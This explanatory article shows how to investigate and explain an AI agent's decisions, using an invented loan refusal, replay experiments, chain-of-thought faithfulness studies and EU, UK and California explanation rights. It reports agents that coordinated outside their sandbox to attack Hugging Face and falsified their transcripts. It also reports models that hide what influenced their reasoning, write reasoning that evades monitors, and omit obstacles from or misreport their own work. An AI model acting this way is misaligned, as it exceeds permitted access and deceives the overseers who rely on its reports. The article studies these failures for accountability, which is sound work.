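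On 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 models achieved an average effect of 51.3 points. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the runs were not repaired by any model. These results show that a strong model can often find a useful correction, even though models often disagree with annotators about where a run went wrong.

Forcing one strong model to make its correction at the last step reduced the effect by 17.1 points. This matters because a method can score well on benchmarks with annotated steps by always naming the last one. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of existing test suites in which that answer was correct in 67% to 96% of cases.

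A correction can succeed at a later step than the one where the fault began. If the invented loan agent had asked the bank for the statement again just before sending the refusal, the run might have ended well, but that wouldn't show that the fault arose there. Canale and Soulis therefore describe their score as a measure of effective intervention, which may not coincide with the earliest cause.

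### The invented loan run, replayed

Suppose the bank later supplies the missing statement, which shows disposable income of 740 euros. The three-month average is then (380 + 440 + 740) / 3 = 520 euros, which is above both the threshold of 450 euros and the referral band. The lender restores its agent to the point just after the failed request. It replaces the bank and the email system with simulated ones, so no real letter goes out, and runs the agent 20 times in each of three versions. All the results below are invented.

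| Version | Refuse | Refer to an officer | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing statement supplied | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Referral rule enforced by software | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The unchanged version is the control. The agent referred the case in 3 of those 20 runs even without the statement, so a refusal was likely from this point but not inevitable. If the lender had replayed only the version with the statement, once, and got an approval, it could not have ruled out that the agent's behavior had changed by chance.

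Supplying the statement cut refusals from 17 to 0, and so did enforcing the referral rule. The refusals therefore needed both a missing month and an unenforced rule, and neither condition alone is *the* cause. The effects of the two remedies also can't be added together, because each lowers the refusal rate by 85 percentage points and there were only 85 points to remove.

One could still divide the credit between the remedies. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, reports that Causal Agent Replay uses Shapley values, the formula behind SHAP, to detect events whose effects overlap or reinforce each other. Suppose applying both remedies also prevents every refusal. Whichever remedy is applied first then removes 85 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 42.5 points. The equal split correctly indicates that the remedies overlap, but it doesn't mean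 that the missing statement was half responsible.

The two remedies also lead to different outcomes, so the better explanation depends on what the applicant wants to know. The missing statement explains why she didn't get the loan, because the agent approved it 19 times out of 20 when the statement was included. No person looked at her case because nothing enforced the referral rule. An explanation that gave only one of these reasons would be accurate but would leave out something she could complain about.

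### What zero out of twenty proves

With the statement supplied, the agent refused in none of 20 runs. By the formula for clean test runs, the highest refusal rate this leaves open at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The agent might therefore still refuse about one in seven applicants in the same position. The lender can write that supplying the statement greatly reduced refusals, but not that it prevents them. The lender has better evidence for the enforced rule than the replay, because an engineer can read the software and check that it blocks every decision letter inside the band.

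The difference between versions is much more certain than the zero. With 17 refusals in 20 unchanged runs, the true rate is probably between 62% and 97%, and even 62% is far above 14%. Detecting smaller effects requires many more runs. The lender would need about 120 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 70%.

### How exact a replay has to be

All of this assumes that the restored agent is in the same position as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases, but they departed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

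The snapshots had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started from the same wrong position. The copies therefore all had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, all the copies matched the original.

The lender could make the same mistake if it checked its replays only against one another. It has to compare at least one unchanged replay with the log of the actual run. Comparing only the final results is not enough, because in this experiment they were the same in every case even though the runs differed along the way. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it doesn't show how often such differences would change a real agent's decision.

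An exact replay may be impossible if the agent used a language model on another company's servers. Mahale cites work showing that a model can answer the same request differently depending on how busy the server is, because the load affects how the server groups requests for processing. The company may also have changed or withdrawn the model since the run.

These obstacles limit what the invented lender can claim. It needs an exact replay to claim that this particular run would have ended in approval with the third statement. Repeated runs can support the claim that the agent usually approves with the third statement, provided that the restored agent behaves like the original on average. The lender's 60 runs support only the second claim, which is probably enough to justify reopening the case.

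Having a model predict what would have happened is a weaker substitute for replaying the step. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and reruns everything that depends on it where possible, and otherwise uses prediction. Predictions may help in choosing which replays to try first. Anyone whose explanation relies on a prediction should say so, because readers will assume that "we tested this" means somebody ran the agent.

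Replays from a restored state are still uncommon in research on agent failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on the subject. One model counted 22 papers that changed an agent's history or state partway through a run, and the other, which applied a stricter standard, counted 13. The first found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the second found three.

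### What records revealed about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was meant to work alone. Errors in the test made the task impossible for many of them. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, shows how much of such an event outsiders can reconstruct. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

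The board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents signed their messages with names they had chosen themselves, so the signatures did not reliably identify who wrote them, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. METR therefore drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more.

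From this, METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although one miss in 100 strictly leaves open a gap of about 5%. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because some broke off early and others had lost sections when an agent's working environment reset.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. It looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, it hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Errors were largest where there were few known times and near the beginning and end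 of transcripts. A time stamp on every log entry would have made this work unnecessary.

Once METR knew the authors and times, it could establish when agents joined the board, when they turned to Hugging Face and who had given them work. Of 30 agents it sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. An account of only these nine agents' own steps would have been incomplete, because part of the explanation was in another agent's transcript.

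In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had tampered with the record so that it showed false tool results. METR's first scan for deception missed this. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, describes the cases they saw as tests that were easy to notice. METR found no sign of more extensive falsification but could not rule it out, since a skilful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

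The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their chains of thought. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal its real reasons.

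METR calls its AI analysts "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analyst did not make clear that an agent's description of a malicious change was deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. But three people could not have read the transcripts themselves in six days, because many were millions of tokens long.

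The records did not contain the answers to other questions. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack that it had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July.

METR also could not test its conclusions about motives by replay, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Nobody could restore one of those agents to the moment before it joined the attack, give it a task it could solve, and see whether it still took part.

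## Establishing why the agent acted

In the invented loan case, replays showed that the agent usually approves the loan once it has the missing bank statement. They did not show why it averaged two months instead of asking the bank again. The lender could look for an answer in the agent's chain of thought or ask the agent, but either source may give a reason that did not influence the refusal.

### Three meanings of "why"

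Someone who asks why an agent acted may want to know which event changed the outcome, what happened inside the model, or which rule would justify the act. In the loan case, these three questions about the refusal have different answers.

| What "why" asks for | Answer in the loan case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The event that made the difference | A statement was missing, and no software enforced the referral rule | Log and replays |
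| The process inside the model | Unknown. The model may have overlooked the failed request, or registered it and treated two months as enough | Chain of thought, internal activity |
| The rule or reason that would justify the act | None, because the lender's rules required a referral at 410 euros | The lender's written rules |

The answer a transparency duty requires depends on the explanation's purpose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) lists trust, debugging, contesting a decision and recourse (finding out how to get a better result). An applicant who contests the refusal needs to know which event made the difference and whether the lender's rules allowed the result. She can win her complaint without learning anything about the model's internal process. She may not need to know about that process even if she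 suspects discrimination. If she thinks her surname counted against her, the lender can replay the case with other surnames and compare the results.

The internal process is more useful to the engineers who have to fix the agent. If the model missed the bank's error message, making the message more prominent might help. If the model registered the error but concluded that two months was enough, the engineers need to add a stricter instruction or a software check.

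As worded, the EU AI Act also requires little information about the model's internals. Bordt and colleagues read the draft Act as requiring transparency about how a system works and reaches its output, but not a complete trace of how it processed the data. Article 13 of the final Act keeps the draft's sentence about interpreting the output almost unchanged.

### Testing chains of thought with hints

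Many experiments on the faithfulness of chains of thought use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

The best-known early results came from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

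Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a professor. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. That is a bad sign for agents, which often read their own earlier notes, although answering multiple-choice questions is very different from their usual work.

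These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or the judging was more lenient. A second automated method of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

Young also used keyword searches to compare how often the chains of thought and the final answers mentioned the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt required exactly one answer, so some models may have kept the final text short for that reason. In either case, a deployer that saves only the agent's final messages loses much of the evidence.

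*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports tests of thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's system cards had stated that such tests no longer worked because recent models hardly used the hints, but the post reports that all thirty models still followed some of them. Every model was more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without help. A lender that inspects only its agent's bad decisions may therefore overestimate how openly the agent reasons in its other decisions.

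The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, the developers of the GPT models, the Gemini models and the newest Claude models show users only a summary of the reasoning, so either the model or the summary may have left out the hint. A deployer that logs the "chain of thought" of such a model faces the same uncertainty, and its log should label the text as a summary.

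### Why incomplete reasoning can still be informative

A chain of thought can leave things out and still reveal what matters, because a model sometimes can't complete a task without it. A language model produces text one piece at a time, each in a single pass through its network. If the prompt contains the hint "the answer is B", the model can use it within one pass without mentioning it. But a calculation with many steps may be too much for one pass, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

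METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. The models received mathematical problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, and others required the models to work it out. In one, an email contained a riddle, and the reply said that adding 4 to the riddle's solution would give the answer. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which a model may have hidden both the steps and the fact that it had a clue.

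The models did not always disclose using the clues, even complex ones. Reasoning also met METR's looser standard if it showed the main steps but gave a false source for them, such as a claim that the model saw a multiplication in a dream. These steps may be reliable even though their stated source is false.

METR then gave a second model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue. This detector recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. Even a detector this accurate would produce many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of the invented lender's 10,000 runs a year contained a problem that a detector could recognise this well, the detector would flag 99 of them, along with 376 harmless runs.

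METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and all three models date from 2025. Some models can also write reasoning that gets past a monitor.

Leaving out a missing month takes no calculation, so if the loan agent's chain of thought doesn't mention the gap, that doesn't show that the model overlooked it. Checking whether 410 is within 10% of 450 takes some arithmetic, so if the chain of thought doesn't mention the referral band, that is slightly better evidence that the model never made the comparison. It is still weak evidence, because a capable model can do simple arithmetic in one pass.

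### From written reasoning to action

Even a complete chain of thought explains an action only if the action follows from it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with agents playing poker. Before each move, the agent wrote its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify staying in, the rule it was applying and its decision.

The agents almost always did what they had decided. Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its stated decision in 0.7% of cases. When a program had to guess the decision from free text, the apparent rate of contradiction was 26.4%, largely because the agent considered several options in its reasoning before settling on one. A deployer can avoid this error by having the agent write its decision in a fixed field.

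The decision itself often did not follow the agent's own rule. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, when 16.7% would have justified staying in. Its stated rule was to raise if the difference was more than 5 points, but it only called, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. Of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, 218 were of this type, and in 217 the agent was more cautious than its rule. Some of this imbalance may come from the game, since any departure from a rule to raise is more cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up a third of Haiku's classified errors but only 8% of those of another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner.

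The loan agent could likewise have written down the 410 euros and the referral rule, and then refused the loan anyway. It would be wrong to cite that rule as the agent's reason, because the rule called for a referral. An investigator can find this fault without access to the model by applying the written rule to the written figures.

There is also evidence that written reasoning influences actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that move around simple grids described in text. The researchers took the beginning of the reasoning from one decision, inserted it into another and forced the model to act. The action followed the inserted reasoning. However, changes in what the model believed about its surroundings did not consistently explain changes in which action it preferred. The text can therefore affect what an agent does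 even if the fact it mentions did not determine the choice.

### Asking the agent afterwards

If the applicant complains two months later, the lender could give the agent the log and ask why it refused. The model would write an answer that fits the log and the question, but that answer may not match the computation behind the refusal. A different model with the same log could write the same answer. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such texts are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output.

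The loan agent might answer that two months were enough because the figures were similar. That is plausible, since 380 and 440 euros are fairly close, but the model may have generated this reason only when asked. *TriEx* (2026), which compares game-playing agents' explanations of their moves with third-party audits, reports systematic failures of faithfulness.

The lender's interests make the problem worse. In a dispute over a refused loan, the party providing the explanation has an incentive to make its decision hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues distinguish such adversarial settings from cooperative ones, such as debugging. They studied methods such as SHAP and LIME, and argue that the provider can choose among many possible explanations without anyone noticing. This is even easier with a language model, because the lender can ask it to explain the decision ten times and send the applicant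 the answer that sounds best. If the lender relies on such answers at all, it should log the question and every reply.

The agent's answer can still suggest what to test. If the agent writes that two months were enough because the figures were similar, an engineer can replay the run with figures of 200 and 620 euros, which have the same average as the original ones, and see whether the agent asks for the third statement.

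### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent often ends a run with a report of what it did, and that report can be misleading even when the model is good at its task. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless set a new high on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

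In the loan case, the missing bank statement is an obstacle of this kind. Suppose the loan agent reported, "Income assessed at 410 euros, below the threshold of 450, refusal sent". The log would support each part of this report, but the report omits the failed request. To find an omission, a reader has to list the failed calls in the log and check whether the report mentions them. Better still, the lender's software could attach that list to every report.

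Agents can also misreport their actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October, partly because in tests it sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or had not performed. If an agent claims an action it never took, a complete log will show that the claim is false because the log will have no entry for that action.

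### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a model's behaviour, could in principle reveal an influence that doesn't appear in the model's written output. But as Chaduvula and colleagues point out, its methods concentrate on a single step of inference. To explain a whole run, researchers would have to connect many such analyses across tool calls and memory.

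Some newer tools translate a model's activations into text. An engineer could translate the activations from just before the loan agent averaged the two figures and get a description of what the model seemed to be representing. If the description mentioned an incomplete set of statements, this would suggest that the model had registered the gap and continued anyway, which its chain of thought might not show.

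A translation can be fluent but wrong, like any other text from a model. Even a correct one may describe information that did not affect the action. Okcu and colleagues gained only limited control over what the agent did by editing activations during its reasoning, whereas transplanted text changed the action. If another company hosts the lender's model, the lender may have no access to the activations.

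### Whether displayed reasoning creates an illusion

Showing people an agent's reasoning may make them think they understand the agent when they don't. Vineis and colleagues attribute this warning to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2026), which argues that users need to understand the cascade of actions an agent could trigger and the risks involved. A chain of thought may not cover either. *Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a paper from the workshop that Ehsan and colleagues organised, goes further and describes chains of thought as fictional narratives that replace causes with a coherent story. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

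In Vineis and colleagues' ratings, people judged that 73% of the summaries a model wrote directly from a trace covered the essential information, yet they rejected nearly half of the summaries as unfaithful. They could do so because they had the trace to check against. An applicant who receives only the summary cannot check it this way and could easily be misled.

Chaduvula and colleagues reply that reasoning traces are necessary but insufficient, and that they are more reliable when someone links each stated intention to the action, the tool's output and the change in the agent's state. These links should reveal any difference between what the agent wrote and what it did.

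The warning is convincing when reasoning is shown on its own, especially to someone who has no log to check it against. The stronger claim, that chains of thought have no causal connection to actions, is hard to reconcile with Okcu and colleagues' transplants or METR's complex clues, where the reasoning text helped determine what the model did.

### Grading a stated reason

A lender can check a stated reason in five steps.

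1. Note whether the agent wrote the reason before or after the action, and whether the text is the original reasoning or a summary.
2. Split the reason into claims that can be true or false separately.
3. Compare each claim with evidence the agent did not write, such as tool results, approvals and the lender's rules.
4. Apply the stated rule to the stated figures and check that the decision follows.
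5. Search the log for failed calls and other obstacles that the reason omits.

The comparison in the third step gives each claim one of four grades. A claim is confirmed if independent evidence establishes it, and contradicted if such evidence rules it out. It is consistent if something in the record fits it but does not establish it, and unsupported if nothing in the record bears on it.

Suppose the invented agent wrote this just before it sent the letter:

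> The three-month average is 410 euros, below the threshold of 450. I considered a referral, but I am refusing because the applicant's income is too low.

| Claim | What the record contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 410 euros is below the threshold | Lending rules with a threshold of 450 | Confirmed |
| 410 euros is a three-month average | Two statements and an error message | Contradicted |
| The agent considered a referral | Nothing about a referral | Unsupported |
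| Low income was the reason for the refusal | A figure below the threshold, followed by a refusal | Consistent |

The fourth step shows another fault. The refusal follows from the threshold as the agent stated it, but the lender's full rules require a referral at 410 euros. The fifth step reveals the failed request, which the agent did not mention.

Only a replay can raise the last claim in the table to "confirmed", and the lender's earlier replays didn't isolate the effect of income. The statement showing 740 euros both raised the average and completed the file, so either change could have ended the refusals. The lender could run the agent again with a third statement showing 410 euros, which would complete the file but leave the average at 410. If the agent still refuses in most runs, after approving almost every time with 740 euros, the difference must come from income. This would confirm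 how the agent usually behaves, but not what happened in the original run.

Without a replay, a claim about an agent's motive can at most be consistent with the evidence, even if the agent seems to reason openly. METR's findings about the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example of such a claim.

A stated reason should be graded no higher than the weakest claim it depends on. The agent's reason for the refusal depends on its claim about the average, which is contradicted, so the lender should treat the whole reason as contradicted, even though two of its four claims are confirmed or consistent. The unsupported claim about a referral does not change this grade, but the lender should not repeat it to the applicant as fact.

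If a model assigns the grades, a person should check at least a sample, because the automated judge in tests by Vineis and colleagues was far more lenient than people were.

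## Giving the explanation to those entitled to it

In the invented loan case, the lender has established that its agent refused the application on two months of evidence and skipped a referral to a loan officer. The applicant, the officer who takes over the case and any authority that handles a complaint can all ask what happened, but they have different rights and need different answers.

### Who can ask, and for what

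| Who asks | Legal basis | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant whom the agent refused on its own | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Meaningful information about the logic, a person's intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Applicant whom an officer refused on the agent's advice | AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
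| Consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assessed by automated means | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation of the assessment and a review |
| Joint account holder | GDPR, Article 15 | Her own data, and its purpose, source and recipients |
| Data protection authority | GDPR, Article 58 | Any information it needs for its tasks |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about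 the logic involved". The company normally has one month to answer a request.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, gives credit applicants a more direct way to get an explanation. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so applicants don't need to show that no person took part. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a review of the decision.

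### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision about someone based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

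Article 86 has three exceptions. It excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, it is subject to restrictions in EU law or in national law that complies with EU law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The third exception makes the article a fallback, most useful where an officer makes the final decision with an agent's help, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply there.

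The wording suits agents better than that of Article 13, which concerns interpreting an output. An agent's role in a "procedure" plausibly includes gathering evidence, calculating the average and deciding whether to involve a person. A letter that mentioned only the comparison of 410 with 450 euros would omit most of that role. Article 86 does not specify how much detail the deployer must give, but according to the Act's preamble the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

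The more natural reading of the Act is that nobody can invoke Article 86 against a credit agent until December 2027. Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems is in Chapter III, whose high-risk rules were postponed in 2026. One could argue that Article 86 has nevertheless applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX.

### What counts as a meaningful explanation

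In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what Article 15(1)(h) requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the personal data to reach the result.

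Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The ruling settles most of that dispute in favour of the person affected.

The Court added that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For agents, this rules out the easiest response, which is to send the applicant the execution trace.

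The words "actually applied" matter just as much. The lender's official procedure uses three monthly statements, but its agent used two. A standard paragraph about how the lender assesses income would therefore be false in this case, although true of most applicants.

The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This works only if the company traces the change through the whole run. "You needed 40 euros more a month" leaves out the referral band, but "With your third statement, your average is 520 euros" is simple arithmetic and gives the applicant something to act on.

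### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would reveal a company's secrets. The Court rejected a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case.

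The duty to explain conflicts with trade secrecy less often than companies suggest, since the Court does not require them to hand over the algorithm. In the loan case, the applicant needs to know that a month was missing and that the lender broke its referral rule. The agent's full instructions may be a trade secret, but she can contest the refusal without reading them. Withholding the 450-euro threshold is harder to justify, and disclosing it to one person after a decision carries less risk of manipulation than publishing it for all future applicants.

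EU law on these requests may still change. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position on GDPR amendments in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The amendments would simplify how organisations handle unfounded or excessive requests and ease some information duties in specific low-risk situations, though a loan refusal would be hard to present as low-risk.

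### When an earlier step is the decision

When a decision involves several steps, the company that sends a refusal may not be the one that determined it. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a figure and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

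Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe people no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give them one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Suppose the lender in the example asked a data company's agent to assess the applicant's income, and the agent replied "insufficient". If the lender nearly always follows such replies, the data company has probably taken an automated decision, and the applicant can demand an explanation from it directly. If the agent had returned only the figures 380 and 440, the argument that the data company took a decision would be much weaker. The agent would have collected evidence without evaluating her, even though its failure to collect the third statement helped cause the refusal.

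The ruling also affects a lender that runs the whole process itself and has an officer sign off at the end. If she confirms whatever the agent recommends, the recommendation may be the real decision despite her signature. This goes a little beyond the ruling, which concerned two separate organisations, but the same gap in protection would arise if a signature were enough. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". An officer may agree with the agent 98% of the time because she is careless or because the agent is right that often, so the lender needs evidence of what she does when the agent is wrong.

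*SCHUFA* does not make every step a decision with its own right to an explanation. A credit bureau query or a failed request for a statement has no significant effect by itself. Together, the two rulings require the lender to identify the steps that largely determined the result and to explain how it used the applicant's data in them.

### The UK regulator looks at the whole workflow

On 8 October 2026, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a call for evidence on agents. UK law now permits most automated decisions with significant effects, but requires safeguards when they are made without meaningful human involvement. The regulator's definition of an agent, quoted by National Law Review (2026), includes systems that set their own intermediate goals, so it covers steps nobody requested.

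Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the regulator's expectations. Organisations must assess the whole workflow, because several decisions can together significantly affect someone. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful involvement. For example, if one of the lender's employees had checked that the application form was complete, they would have taken part in the run without influencing the refusal. Like the AEPD in Spain, the regulator expects the reviewer to have enough authority and training.

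The regulator also questions whether a general explanation before a workflow begins is enough, since an agent's data sources and recipients can change with every run. It accepts that notices and approval steps during the run add "friction", but thinks they may be necessary. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the organisation should be able to reconstruct what happened, and the regulator suggests logs as a way to do this.

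Applicants also need to know whom to ask. According to Legal 500, some developers describe themselves as controllers (the organisations legally responsible for a use of personal data) only for building, maintaining and securing their systems. The regulator wants the term read broadly and suggests that whoever sets an agent's permissions may take on a controller's responsibilities. A software company that decides which bank data a lending agent retrieves could also owe applicants answers.

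These positions show how the regulator reads existing law, but they are not yet final guidance. The call closed on 20 November. Four days later, ICO director Malcolm (2026) announced in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance would follow in spring 2027. The evidence will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution

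The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities from around the world, adopted a resolution on agents in Brussels in November 2026. The ICO co-sponsored it. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, Canada's privacy commissioner was the lead sponsor, and the resolution focuses on applying data protection duties and on the importance of human oversight. It follows the Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025).

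A resolution like this does not give the loan applicant a new right. It is useful mainly as a sign that many authorities intend to apply existing duties to agents, so a company that operates in several countries should not expect regulators to wait for a special law.

### California's rules

California's regulations on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must notify people before using the technology for such decisions and, with exceptions, let them opt out. If a person asks, the business must also explain the system's purpose and logic, how it used the output and the outcome for that person.

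California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than "draws strongly", but it lets a business remove the right to an explanation by organising such a review. Article 86 would still cover many decisions reviewed in this way in the EU. California also lets businesses leave trade secrets out of their explanations without the case-by-case review by an authority or court that the Court of Justice requires.

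The invented applicant would probably gain little from these rules if she lived in California. The rules count lending as a significant decision, but the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law. She would rely mainly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal. The federal model form lists both "income insufficient" and "unable to verify income" as standard reasons, and the second would be more accurate in her case.

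### Why the same answer does not suit everyone

Legal rights determine who can ask, but a useful answer also depends on what the person already knows. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, describe a role by three things:

R = ⟨Q_R, S_R, V_R⟩

Q_R is the set of questions that someone in role R legitimately needs answered. S_R is what they know about the system's structure, for example from documentation, and V_R is what they can see of its actual runs, such as in logs. The system is transparent to them if S_R and V_R are enough to answer the questions in Q_R. The same system can therefore be transparent to an auditor but not to an applicant.

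Seeing a few true facts may not be enough to tell what produced a result. Suppose someone can see six scores that feed into a result, but not a seventh route to it. Brännström and colleagues show that she cannot conclude that the six scores produced the result, because the hidden route might have overridden them.

They applied the method to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviewed applicants and later scored each answer separately, sending some answers to outside human scorers without telling its users. Applicants could easily assume that one system had followed the whole conversation. A rejected applicant knew what she had said but not how the tool had scored it. An appeals assessor could see the answers and scores, and might notice strong answers with low scores, but could not find out who or what had produced the scores.

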